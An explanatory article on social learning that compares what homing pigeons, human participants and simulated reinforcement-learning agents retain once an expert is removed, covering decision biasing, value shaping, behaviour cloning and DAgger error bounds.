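# What a novice learner keeps when the expert that taught it is removed

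## What an expert can pass on, and how survival is tested

Social learning is learning that draws on the behaviour of others. An apprentice works beside a baker, a young bird flies home with an older one, and a computer program trains alongside another that has already mastered the task. Such learners often do well while the expert is present, but that doesn't show how much they can do alone. Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists study this with much the same experiment. A novice spends a training phase with an expert, then the experimenter removes the expert and measures how the novice does alone in a test phase.

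In 2016 researchers at Oxford repeatedly released homing pigeons from a farm 8.6 km from their loft. A pigeon released repeatedly from one site settles on its own route home, usually not the shortest one. Some birds learned the way alone, some with a partner equally new to the site, and some made their first twelve flights beside a bird that already had a route. *Pigeons retain partial memories of homing paths years after learning them* (Collet, Sasaki and Biro, 2021) describes a test three to four years later, in which each bird that was still available made one solo flight from the same farm. None had flown from there in between. Birds from all three groups did better than pigeons that had never seen the site, but they had partly forgotten their old routes. What they retained was less precise than an exact path, and flight tracks alone do not show what it was.

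### Actions, values, goals and world models

The terms used to classify what a novice has kept come mostly from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in a *state*, such as a square in a maze. It takes an *action*, such as a step to the left, receives a *reward*, which is a number (often zero), and enters a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The *reward function* R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and so defines the agent's goal. A *world model* is the agent's beliefs about which state follows from which action.

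*Value* is the least obvious of these terms, and it has nothing to do with moral values. The value of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect to follow from it. A step down an empty corridor earns nothing in itself, but it has a high value if food lies at the end. In a world without chance, and for an agent that acts as well as possible afterwards, the definition is:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

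Here s′ is the state that the action leads to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If chance affects which state follows, one averages over the possible next states.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways an agent can arrive at such values. A model-free learner keeps a table of values. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the state it reached, and moves the old entry towards that sum by a fraction set by the learning rate. It keeps no record of where actions lead. A model-based learner stores the reward function and a world model, and computes values from them when it has to choose.

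Model-free choice takes little computation because the answer is already in the table. But if a reward changes or a passage closes, a model-free learner generally has to travel through the affected places again before its earlier entries are correct. A model-based learner only has to find out about the change. Russek and colleagues call this difference categorical, not just a difference in learning speed.

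### Four things to take from an expert

*Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (Wu, Vélez and Cushman, 2022) uses similar distinctions to divide up what one person can learn from another. A learner can copy the demonstrator's actions without knowing why they work (policy imitation). It can also infer the demonstrator's values (how good each action is as a means to an end), their beliefs about how the world works, or the rewards they are after. The paper argues that the more flexible strategies require more computation. Copying requires little, but the copied action is useful only in situations where it still works.

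Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2023), in *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms*, give the example of baking sourdough at high altitude. Someone who has only memorised the quantities and times cannot adjust them well, but someone who knows what the loaf should be like and understands the basic process can bake it hotter or longer.

What a novice learns can differ from what it takes from the expert, though. A novice that only follows an expert around visits places it might not have found alone, and it can build its own values and map from what happens there. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of this.

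### A junction with two rewards

In a simple example, a corridor leads to a junction. Turning left takes the novice one step into the left arm, and one more step reaches a reward of 10. The right arm has the same layout, but its reward is 4. A run ends when the novice collects a reward. The expert always turns left. With γ at 0.9, the last step in the left arm has a value of 10, turning left at the junction has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and turning right has a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

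Three novices train with this expert:

- The copying novice stores only a rule: walk up the corridor and turn left at the junction.
- The value novice is model-free. It has walked to the end of both arms, so it has the 9 and the 3.6 in its table, but it has never turned back inside an arm, and its entry for doing so is still zero.
- The map novice stores the whole layout and the two rewards.

We assume that the value novice and the map novice always take the action with the highest value, break ties with a coin toss, and learn at the full rate, so each new observation replaces the old entry.

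| Test | Copying novice | Value novice | Map novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert leaves and nothing else changes | Gets 10 at once | Gets 10 at once | Gets 10 at once |
| The start moves to the right arm | Has no rule for this place and must search like a beginner | Takes the 4; one trial step back to the junction would correct it | Walks back and gets 10 at once |
| The rewards swap | Turns left for 4 every time | Needs at least two runs down each arm to prefer the right | Needs at least one run down each arm |
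| A barrier closes the left arm | Walks into the barrier every time | Hits the barrier nine times, then turns right for 4 | Hits the barrier once, then turns right for 4 |

An experimenter who took the expert away and changed nothing else would find three perfect novices. Only the other tests tell them apart.

When the start moves to the right arm, the only action the value novice has tried there is continuing along the arm, which has a value of 4. It could keep collecting 4 indefinitely. If it took a single random step back to the junction, the value of turning back would rise to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the junction's entries are already correct. The copying novice may be worse off than the table suggests. Its rule may be to turn its body left rather than to go in a fixed direction on the map. If so, and it wanders back to the junction from the right arm, turning left takes it down the corridor,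 away from both rewards.

After the swap, the value novice turns left and finds 4, which changes only its entry for the last step. On the second run the change reaches the junction, where the value of turning left drops from 9 to 3.6, equal to the old entry for turning right. The novice breaks the tie at random, so it eventually turns right, and the 10 it finds there also takes two runs to affect the junction. With ten squares in each arm, a change reaches the junction only on the eleventh run. With a lower learning rate, the entry for turning left falls towards 3.6 but never below it, so a value novice that never explores keeps turning left forever. The map novice does not foresee the swap either. It goes left, finds 4, and faces a tie because its map still lists 4 for the right arm. But it needs only one visit to each end to learn the swap, however long the arms are.

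Psychologists can separate learning about a change from acting on it. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants learned two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by its own reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second stimulus onwards, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they chose between the two first stimuli, which they had not seen since the change. The equivalent test at the junction would be to place the novice inside each arm, let it collect the new reward, and return it to the corridor. The map novice would then turn right on its first run, but the value novice would still turn left because its entries at the junction would still be 9 and 3.6.

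The value novice behaves most oddly when a barrier blocks the left turn, bumping into it nine times before turning right. Each bump leaves the novice at the junction, which still has a high value because of the blocked turn. The value of turning left therefore falls by only a tenth per bump, from 9 to 8.1, then 7.3, and so on, until the ninth bump brings it to about 3.5, just below the 3.6 for turning right. A small penalty for each wasted step would make the novice switch sooner.

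### How often the world changes

Three of the four tests involve a change, which puts copied actions at a disadvantage. In a world that never changed, a novice that copied would lose nothing and would save some work. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman give a simple mathematical model of this. Each person picks one of two actions, one leading to a good outcome and the other to a bad one. Between generations, with probability Δ, a shock redraws at random which action leads to which outcome, and a copied action is then no better than a random choice. The chance that no shock strikes over n handovers is (1 − Δ)ⁿ. With a one-in-ten chance of a shock per generation, that is 59% after five handovers.

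A learner in the model can instead accept a penalty to copy the goal and work out how to reach it. It then gets the outcome it aims for even if the action that leads there has changed. This protects the learner only partly, because the person it observes may already be using an outdated action. If the learner adopts the resulting bad outcome as its goal, it will reliably produce that outcome.

Some evidence suggests that the rate of change matters for people too. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, had 1,093 people play a fishing game in chains of six generations, each leaving written advice for the next. The advice of people who fished well was more likely to reach the next generation. In half the chains each bait kept catching the same fish, and in the other half the pairing reversed every generation.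 By the last generation of the stable chains, 95.5% of messages mentioned a bait and 23.6% mentioned a fish. In the changing chains, 78.7% mentioned a goal (a fish), which fits the theory. More surprisingly, 79.8% of messages in these chains also mentioned a bait, mostly to explain which fish it caught, and this information was often out of date by the time anyone read it. Performance improved over the generations only in the stable chains.

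The claim that goals take more effort to learn than actions has weaker support. *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2025) analysed the choices of 226 people who watched a mentor choose fishing boats. The participants knew which boat tended to catch which fish, but not which fish was valuable at the time. On trials where copying the mentor and inferring the mentor's goal pointed to different boats, they chose in line with the goal 62% of the time on average. Raising the reward tenfold did not change that figure, although it should have increased it if people save the more effortful method for when the benefit is larger. One explanation offered in the paper is that inferring the goal was easy here because participants already knew what each boat tended to catch. If so, goals are not always harder to learn than actions,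 and the difficulty depends on how much else the novice has to work out.

### What a fair test requires

A good score in the test phase does not show that the novice kept anything from the expert, since it may have learned the task through its own practice. The score has to be compared with that of a solo baseline, an otherwise identical learner that spent the training phase practising without an expert. At the junction, such a learner would probably have tried both arms and would score 10. If a novice also scores 10, comparing it with an untrained learner, which picks an arm at random and averages 7, would credit the expert with 3 points that the novice could probably have gained alone.

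The pigeon study compared birds that had learned beside an expert with both naive birds and birds that had learned alone. The expert-taught birds clearly outperformed the naive ones. Collet and colleagues found no sign that they had retained more or less than the birds that had learned alone, but few solo-trained birds were left by then, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The experienced birds were also older on average than the naive ones, which might have explained their better flights. To check this, the researchers released the returning birds from a second site, 10.4 km from the loft in roughly the opposite direction, where none of them had flown before. Their advantage disappeared there, which points to memory of the farm rather than to age or general practice at homing.

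The score also has to come from a period with no expert present, which can be hard to arrange. *Fishy culture in a changing world* (Brown and Webster, 2025) describes an experiment in which Laland and Williams trained guppies to take one of two routes to food, then gradually replaced them with untrained fish. Three days after the last trained fish had gone, the shoals still preferred its route. Such a preference persisted even when the other route was more efficient. But each guppy was still swimming with others that knew the way, so the result does not show what any of them would have done alone.

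Whether the novice keeps learning during the test can change the ranking. Suppose the rewards at the junction swap. If the experimenter stops all three novices from learning, each turns left and gets 4 per run, so they look equally bad. If they can keep learning and the coin tosses are lucky, ten runs would earn the map novice 94, the value novice 88 and the copying novice 40. Keßler and colleagues let all their simulated learners keep learning, including the solo ones. The pigeons had one flight each, so they could not practise between flights.

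Keeping a skill and relearning it quickly are therefore different achievements, and a single average over the test phase doesn't distinguish them. Researchers who study transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another, measure them separately. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines *jumpstart* as the learner's initial performance on the new task. *Time to threshold* is the amount of learning it needs to reach a set level. *Asymptotic performance* is its final level, and the *transfer ratio* divides that level by the one a learner reaches without transfer.

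A lead over the solo baseline on the first run after the expert is removed is the best sign that a novice has kept something usable. A novice without that lead may still reach the threshold sooner than the baseline, which would mean it kept something that its first actions did not show. Final performance is less useful here because every learner reaches the same level on an easy task.

One also has to decide which training to count. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes *weak transfer*, which counts only training on the new task, from *strong transfer*, which counts all earlier training as well. The novice's time with the expert should surely count, since the solo learner was practising too. The expert's own training has to be counted when deciding whether to train an expert, but can be ignored if one is already available.

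## Steering a novice's choices or raising its values: a controlled simulation

An expert can influence a novice without explaining anything and without the novice working out what the expert wants. In *decision biasing*, the expert's behaviour influences the novice's choice of action but does not change its stored values. In *value shaping*, the expert's behaviour directly raises the novice's stored value for the actions the expert took. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) describes decision biasing as the simplest way to use advice, because it changes only how the learner explores. The learner then learns from the effects of following the advice.

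Value shaping should therefore outlast the expert, while decision biasing should leave only what the novice happened to learn along the way. Keßler and colleagues tested this in simulations with and without a world model and found that the world model matters a great deal.

### The board and the expert

Each simulation uses a board of 10 by 10 squares, divided into four quadrants. Every quadrant has its own fixed walls and one square that can hold a reward. The program shuffles and rotates the quadrants, which gives 4! × 4⁴ = 6,144 possible boards. It then randomly assigns rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75 to the four reward squares. Each observed reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 10, so one visit gives only a rough estimate of a square's value.

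An episode starts on one of the four central squares. The learner moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Every action that earns no positive reward carries a penalty of 1. The episode ends when the learner finds a positive reward, or after 40 actions, so a learner that settles for 25 can't go on to find the 75 elsewhere on the board in that episode. Since the penalty for walking is small compared with the gaps between rewards, an expert helps most by showing which square to head for.

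The expert is a model-based learner that has already practised alone on the same board for 120 episodes. The novice spends ten episodes with the expert in view and ten without it. It keeps its values and world model between episodes and continues learning throughout the test phase. Keßler and colleagues ran three experiments of 1,000 simulations each. In the first, they only removed the expert. In the other two, they also swapped two rewards or moved the starting squares.

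### Six learners

All six learners update their values by Q-learning, a standard model-free method:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R(s) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This is the model-free update described earlier, with α as the learning rate. The brackets contain the gap between the old entry and the new estimate. Every entry starts at 1. The learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), so it favors actions with higher values but sometimes tries others. A larger β makes it choose the highest-valued action more often.

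Three of the learners are also model-based. They store B(s′ | s, a), the estimated probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and correct it after every move:

B(s′ | s, a) ← B(s′ | s, a) + η × [δ − B(s′ | s, a)]

Here δ is 1 for the square where the learner ended up and 0 for all others, and η is a second learning rate. If η is 0.2 and the estimate for a move is 0.5, one success raises it to 0.6 and a second raises it to 0.68.

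These learners use the world model to practise in imagination, by a method known as Dyna-Q. After each real action the learner runs a random number of planning rounds. In each round it

1. picks a state it has seen before,
2. picks an action it has already taken there,
3. looks up the reward and next state in its world model, and
4. applies the Q-learning update as if it had just made the move.

News of a reward can travel back many squares this way within one episode, and not just one as in a model-free learner.

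One model-free and one model-based learner practise alone and serve as solo baselines. Two others use decision biasing, which mixes two policies during the training phase:

π = (1 − ω) × π_own + ω × π_social

The social policy always takes the step that brings the novice closest to where it last saw the expert, and ω is the weight given to this policy. If ω is 0.8 and the novice has no preference among the four directions, it steps towards the expert 85% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25). After the expert is removed, this falls to 25%.

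This novice follows the expert's position rather than copying its moves. If the expert finishes first, the novice keeps heading for the spot where the expert stopped. The model-based novice uses its world model to estimate distance as the expected number of moves. The model-free novice counts squares as if there were no walls, so it can get stuck pushing against a wall with the expert on the other side. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the model-based novice is also better at following.

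The last two learners use value shaping. Whenever the expert takes action a in state s, the novice adds a fixed bonus κ (kappa) to its own entry for that action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ

This works even when the novice is far from the expert. The novice receives a mark on every move of the expert's route, whereas the decision-biased novice uses only the expert's latest position. The rule is adapted from *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020), which found that value shaping fitted people's choices best when the demonstrator was skilled. The paper's version moves the entry part of the way towards a ceiling of 1, while the version for the board adds the full bonus with each demonstration and has no ceiling.

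### What decision biasing leaves in memory

The mixture rule itself has no effect after the expert is removed. The novice keeps only the values, and perhaps the world model, that it built while following the expert.

For a model-free novice this can be surprisingly little. Suppose the expert leads it along the same route to the 75 in all ten training episodes, with a learning rate of 0.1, no discounting and no noise. The update rule then gives these entries for the moves on the route:

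| Move | Entry after ten guided walks |
|---|---|
| Last before the reward | 49 |
| Second to last | 20 |
| Third to last | 5.3 |
| Fourth to last | 1.0 |
| Any earlier move | 0.35 |
| A direction the novice never tried | 1 |

Near the reward, the novice has learned where to go. Further back, the reward has hardly affected what it has learned, and each walk has added only the penalty for a step, so the novice rates the expert's route slightly below directions it has never tried. If the reward is more than four moves away, a novice starting at the centre is a little less likely than an untrained one to set off the right way. These round numbers are illustrative, but they show how a novice could walk a good route ten times and still be unable to start it alone.

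A model-based novice with the same ten walks has a record of where each move led, so its planning rounds can carry the 75 back to the centre. The expert never altered the novice's values directly, so they are based only on its own experience and what it could work out from that.

### How a value bonus fades

Value shaping leaves a mark in the table, but the novice's own experience gradually wears it away. To see how fast, compare two novices that differ only in that one of them has an extra κ in a single entry. Suppose both make that move repeatedly and that the new estimate, or target, is always the same number T. Each visit changes the entry to

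(1 − α) × Q + α × T

The term α × T is the same for both novices, so it cancels when we subtract one entry from the other. Each visit therefore multiplies the difference by 1 − α, and after n visits the remaining excess is

κ × (1 − α)ⁿ

With a learning rate of 0.1, a bonus of 10 falls to 9 after one visit, to about 3.5 after ten, and below 1 only after 22. If the novice never makes the move, the bonus stays at 10 however much time passes. For a model-based novice, imagined visits also reduce the bonus, so it may fade in fewer episodes. However, Dyna-Q rehearses only actions the novice has taken itself.

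The assumption of a fixed target is often wrong on the board, because the next move on the expert's route usually has a bonus too. Take the last two moves before a reward, each with one bonus of 10, and ignore discounting. The last move's excess shrinks to 3.5 after ten walks, as before. The move before it draws its target from that inflated entry, so its excess is

κ × [(1 − α)ⁿ + n × α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

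This comes to about 7.4, and to 9.3 for the third-to-last move. This assumes the marked move is the best one at its square even without the bonus. The marks therefore fade first near the reward and persist longest near the start, where the model-free decision-biased novice has learned least.

Repeated demonstrations also add up. If the expert makes the move once and the novice then makes it once in each of ten training episodes, the excess in a single entry with a fixed target reaches about 59. With further episodes it would level off at 90, which is more than the largest reward on the board, 75. Keßler and colleagues chose κ by tuning, and the value of 10 used here is only for convenience, but the example shows that a shaped entry can be a poor estimate of future reward while still steering the novice toward the right move.

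The value-shaped novice sees which actions the expert takes and stores a preference for them in its value table, so it is a bit misleading to think of it as having received the expert's values. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* describes a method in which the learner keeps a separate record of the teacher's feedback and adds it to its own values only when choosing an action. The learner could keep using that record after the teacher left, and drop it if it turned out to be wrong. None of the six learners on the board can do this.

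### Removing the expert

With the expert present, all four social learners earned more than the better of the two solo learners, which was the model-based one. The value-shaped novices reached the expert's level, and having a world model made no difference to them. The novices then diverged:

| Novice | Expert removed | Rewards also swapped | Start also moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing, model-free | Falls below the model-free solo learner | Similar collapse | Similar collapse |
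| Decision biasing, model-based | Keeps improving and overtakes both value-shaped novices | Drops, then recovers | Improves slightly |
| Value shaping, model-free | Stays stable | Drops at first | Dips slightly, then recovers quickly |
| Value shaping, model-based | Stays stable | Drops, then recovers | Dips slightly, then recovers quickly |

The clearest evidence that novices kept something comes from the value-shaped ones, whose performance held up immediately after the expert was removed, before they had time to relearn. The model-free novice is the more striking case because it had no map to fall back on, and the values raised along the expert's route were enough to sustain its performance.

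The model-based decision-biased novice gained its lead over the value-shaped novices later in the test phase, so some of that lead must come from learning alone. Keßler and colleagues attribute it to better replanning once the expert's influence was gone. During training, that influence could conflict with what the novice had learned for itself. It may also have helped that the novice's values contained no bonuses to unlearn. The result goes against the simple expectation that decision biasing leaves less behind than value shaping. A novice can keep a good deal from an expert that biased only its decisions, provided it can make use of the experience.

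The collapse of the model-free decision-biased novice is harder to interpret. Keßler and colleagues attribute it to over-reliance on the expert, which left the novice with unreliable values away from the expert's path. That fits the update rule, but the tuning may have worsened the collapse. The researchers used an automatic search to find the settings with which each learner earned the most, counting all twenty episodes for the solo learners but only the ten training episodes for the social learners. Only the solo learners' settings were therefore chosen partly for performance after training, which is when the learners are compared.

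This should make the test-phase successes of the other social learners more convincing, since they did well under settings chosen for a different situation. It leaves some doubt about the result for the novice that collapsed. If ω is high, that novice makes few choices of its own in training, so β hardly affects its score there and the search has little basis for choosing β, yet β governs every choice in the test phase. A version tuned on all twenty episodes might follow the expert less closely and do better alone.

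When the researchers let the tuning search set the social learners' learning rates, it repeatedly settled on low ones, which suppressed individual learning and led to poor test performance. They therefore gave the social learners the rates that worked best for the solo learners. The search apparently settled on low rates because a novice judged only on the reward it gets beside an expert gains little from learning much itself.

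The expert was also removed abruptly, with the social policy at full weight in the tenth episode and at zero in the eleventh. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a more gradual method. The learner stores the values it derives from advice in a second table and adds them to its own when it chooses an action. The weight of the advice shrinks to zero before learning ends. As in decision biasing, the learner's main values stay free of the advice, but the learner has to rely on them more and more while it can still get help. In the paper's two test domains, good advice sped up learning without changing the policy that the learner was approaching. Withdrawing the expert gradually might have kept the model-free decision-biased novice from failing, or at least spread its failures over the training phase, where it could have learned from them.

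### Swapping rewards and moving the start

In the second experiment, Keßler and colleagues swapped the values of two randomly chosen reward squares when they removed the expert. Performance dropped at first for every learner except the model-free solo learner, presumably because its performance was already the lowest. All the model-based learners recovered.

The drop was a particular problem for the value-shaped novices, because the bonuses now sometimes led them to the wrong place. Suppose the old route is now worth 5 less than an alternative the novice already knows, but its first move still has a bonus of 10. With a fixed target and a learning rate of 0.1, the novice needs seven visits before the alternative has the higher entry, which takes most of the test phase at one visit per episode.

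Some swaps are less harmful. Three of the six possible pairs of reward squares exclude the 75, so in about half the simulations the largest reward stayed put and the expert's old route usually remained the best one. The average results combine these cases with the ones where the route had become misleading, so they probably understate how badly value shaping does when the expert's advice is out of date.

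The researchers also compared each learner's final values with the best possible values for the new rewards. The social learners' values were more accurate than the solo learners', again except for the model-free decision-biased novice. The comparison included only states that the learner had visited. This is sensible, since an unvisited state would still have its starting value, but it means that learners may have been scored on different parts of the board, with fewer states counted for a learner that kept to a narrow path.

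In the third experiment, the starting squares moved one square towards the corners. This hardly affected the solo learners, and both model-based social learners stayed clearly ahead of the model-based solo learner throughout the test phase. The change was mild because each new start was only a step or two from an old one, and a novice had probably crossed many of these squares in training. At the junction, however, moving the start put the novice in a place from which it had never had to turn back.

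Keßler and colleagues conclude that social learning at the level of actions is fragile under environmental change unless the novice is model-based. The weakness is real, but environmental change doesn't seem to have caused it, because the model-free decision-biased novice collapsed in much the same way when the expert was removed and nothing else changed. It had no way to act alone, so we can learn little from the later experiments about how it would have coped with a new situation if it had been competent in the old one.

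None of the experiments moved the walls, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Moving them would have been the most direct test of whether the novices had learned the layout, and it could have shown a serious weakness of value shaping. Suppose a model-free novice can go two ways, each truly worth 30, but leftover bonuses have raised its value for the expert's way to 40. If a new wall blocks the expert's way, that value falls only slowly, as it did with the barrier at the junction. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the first bump into the wall lowers it by just 0.14. A novice that always chose the move with the highest value would need about 75 bumps to switch, almost two full episodes. The learners on the board choose with some randomness and would escape sooner, but the bonus would still delay them. A model-based novice would at least record that the move now leads nowhere.

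### Similarity to the expert's values and world model

The researchers also measured *value transfer*, the rank correlation between each learner's values and the expert's at the end of the simulation. A rank correlation compares the order of the values and ignores their size. Every social learner except the model-free decision-biased one resembled the expert more closely than the solo learners did. The resemblance was strongest near the rewards.

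The researchers measured *belief transfer*, which applies only to the model-based learners, by correlating the novice's estimated transition probabilities with the expert's. Any learner that explores the same board will come to resemble the expert to some extent, so they used the model-based solo learner's similarity to the expert as a baseline. Decision biasing and value shaping raised similarity above this baseline by about the same amount, and the gain was again larger near the rewards. When the start moved, most of the similarity remained, and it varied less among the social learners than among the solo ones.

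No novice had access to the expert's world model. Each built its own from the places the social rules led it to. Uchiyama, Tennie and Wu (2023), in *Model-Based Assimilation Transmits and Recombines World Models*, had proposed that people build world models this way. They argue that imitation changes what a learner experiences, and that the learner then turns this experience into a world model using the same processes it uses to learn alone. They suggest that replay of past experience in the hippocampus does for the brain what Dyna-Q does in the simulation.

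If that is how the novice acquires its beliefs, it should inherit the gaps in the expert's knowledge more readily than the expert's mistakes. Suppose an expert wrongly believes a passage is blocked and always walks around it. A novice that follows will also know little about the passage, but it won't store the false belief, and it would begin to learn the truth if it accidentally stepped into the opening. "Transfer" is therefore a loose term for this process, since the novice's map resembles the expert's because both have visited the same places.

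The resemblance was measured at the end of the simulation, when each novice had spent as many episodes alone as with the expert, so it is harder to tell when it arose. A novice that already knew the way to the 75 would have kept going there in the test phase and improved its values and map around it. Good performance could therefore have produced some of the similarity, as well as resulting from it. Measuring right after the tenth episode, when the expert left, would have separated what the novice had learned by then from what it added later. The value-shaped novices' learning rule also writes the expert's choices directly into the value table, which almost guarantees some agreement in rank order even if the novice has learned little about future rewards.

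The simulations show that a novice can end up with a more expert-like world model without inferring anything about the expert's mind. None of the six learners tried to work out the expert's goal, so the simulations can't compare them with one that did. A novice that inferred goals might have recognised after a few demonstrations that the expert was heading for a particular square, and then planned its own way there from any start. It would also have needed more computation, which is the main argument for the simpler rules, and after a swap it could have been just as wrong about where to go.

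Keßler and colleagues suggest that their results might help explain why humans copy even irrelevant actions while chimpanzees tend to copy outcomes, since a learner that plans well gets more out of copying. But they tested no people or animals, and they say that experiments with people are still needed. The review *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* also calls for more empirical work on the relative importance of decision biasing and value shaping. An experiment modelled on the board would have to remove the demonstrator and let participants continue alone for several episodes, because the model-based decision-biased novice took the lead only after a while on its own.

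## Copying the expert's actions

The simulated novices on the board all learned values and used them to choose their moves. *Behaviour cloning* leaves values out. The novice learns the expert's policy directly by predicting what the expert would do in each situation. The copying novice at the junction, with its one rule for one corridor, was a very small example. The usual procedure has four steps:

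1. Record the expert doing the task, usually many times.
2. Cut the recordings into pairs, each made up of a state s and the action a that the expert took there.
3. Adjust the novice's policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over all the pairs.
4. Run the policy without the expert.

Problems start at the fourth step, because the novice's own actions now determine what it sees next. A driver who steers slightly wide sees a different stretch of road, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph doesn't affect the next. If the expert never steered wide, the recordings contain no example of how to get back, so the novice has to guess, and another error may take it even further from anything recorded. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss in performance from such compounding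 errors can grow with the square of the length of the task.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. In the states the expert visits, the novice chooses a different action with probability ε, averaged over the steps. Let ε_t be the error rate at step t, so the ε_t sum to Tε.

Until its first mistake, the novice is exactly where the expert would have been. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that we assume the worst, which is the full cost of 1 on every remaining step. There are never more than T of these, so the expected extra cost is at most T × Tε:

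cost of novice ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

With T = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.01, the bound T²ε is 100² × 0.01 = 100. A learner that fails at every step fails 100 times, so the bound guarantees nothing.

This bound is loose because it counts 100 bad steps even if the mistake comes at the end. Suppose instead that the novice has a 1% chance of error at every step and cannot recover from its first mistake. It then completes all 100 steps without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and takes about 37 bad steps on average. If the task is twice as long, the average rises to about 114, roughly three times as many.

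Reversible mistakes do less damage. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give a formula for the number of mistakes a learner makes when it predicts each item of a sequence from the one before and an error persists until a second error cancels it. For 100 items and a 1% error rate, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with one if the learner always saw the correct previous item.

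### Labels for the novice's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In the next round the novice acts, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the novice reached. The novice then trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. This gives the novice examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

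If the novice's error rate is ε in the states that it visits itself, the bound becomes

cost of novice ≤ cost of expert + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof uses runs in which the novice takes the first few steps and the expert finishes. Giving the novice one more step adds at most u, and only if the two disagree at that step. Over T steps, the added cost is at most uTε.

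With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the extra cost is at most u, the most that one slip can add if the expert takes over afterward. If the expert can always repair a slip at a cost of 5, the bound is 5 instead of 100. If a slip is fatal, u can be as high as 100 and the advantage disappears. The two error rates are also measured in different states, and 1% may be harder to reach in the varied states that a clumsy novice gets into than on the expert's usual path.

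The researchers tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game with a track floating in space, a novice trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were too similar. With DAgger, the novice stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned novice often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so the recordings had no examples of getting past an obstacle from right beside it.

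### Longer tasks without more demonstrations

The quadratic bound starts from a fixed error rate per step. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied how many demonstrations the novice needs. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate their result. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the novice's loss of reward is at most a constant times

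R × log(|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of policies the novice can represent, R is the largest possible total reward in a run, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear in the formula.

In a simpler version of the argument, the novice chooses among a million fixed policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks any that matches all the recordings. A policy that departs from the expert in more than 1% of runs has less than a 0.99ⁿ chance of matching all n recorded runs. With about 1,840 runs, the chance that any such policy matches them all is below 1%. The same number of runs is enough whether each has ten steps or ten thousand, because a longer recording has more steps at which a bad policy can fail to match.

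This is consistent with the quadratic bound. If the novice makes one mistake in 1% of its 100-step runs, its error rate per step, ε, is 0.01%, and T²ε is 1.

The result assumes that the novice can represent the expert's policy and trains with the logarithmic loss described above. It also assumes that the total reward does not grow with the length of the task, as when a maths answer is either right or wrong. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adds that the policy must share its parameters across time steps. If the novice learned a separate rule for every step, a longer task would have far more possible policies, and the result would again depend on length through log |Π|. Foster, Block and Misra showed that when the assumptions hold, even methods that can question the expert do no better in the worst case.

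### When plain cloning falls short

A novice often can't represent the expert's policy, perhaps because its network is too small or because it sees less than the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports tests of cloning and DAgger on simulated walking bodies, with tasks of 50 to 450 steps. Cloning got markedly worse as tasks got longer, while DAgger declined less. Foster, Block and Misra had found that task length made little difference in similar tasks when the novice could represent the expert's policy. Together, the results suggest that the mismatch between novice and expert matters more than a shortage of demonstrations.

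Some of what a small novice fails to copy may not matter. An expert may choose between two equally good routes in a complicated but pointless way, and a cloned policy has to use capacity to reproduce that choice. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) propose OVI, a method that queries the expert along the novice's own path but needs to represent only the expert's values. In their experiments, OVI beat cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the novice's network was much smaller than the expert's. They also prove that recordings alone cannot provide this benefit.

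Robots can't copy an expert's actions exactly, because actions such as the angle of a joint are continuous. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which errors grow as 2ᵀ over T steps. Many robot policies choose a chunk of k actions at once and carry them out without taking a new observation, which reduces the growth to about (k + 1)^(T/k). Over 20 steps, with chunks of five, errors grow by a factor of about 1,300 instead of about a million. A policy that chooses each action from an older observation does equally well, presumably because its errors take longer to affect its choices.

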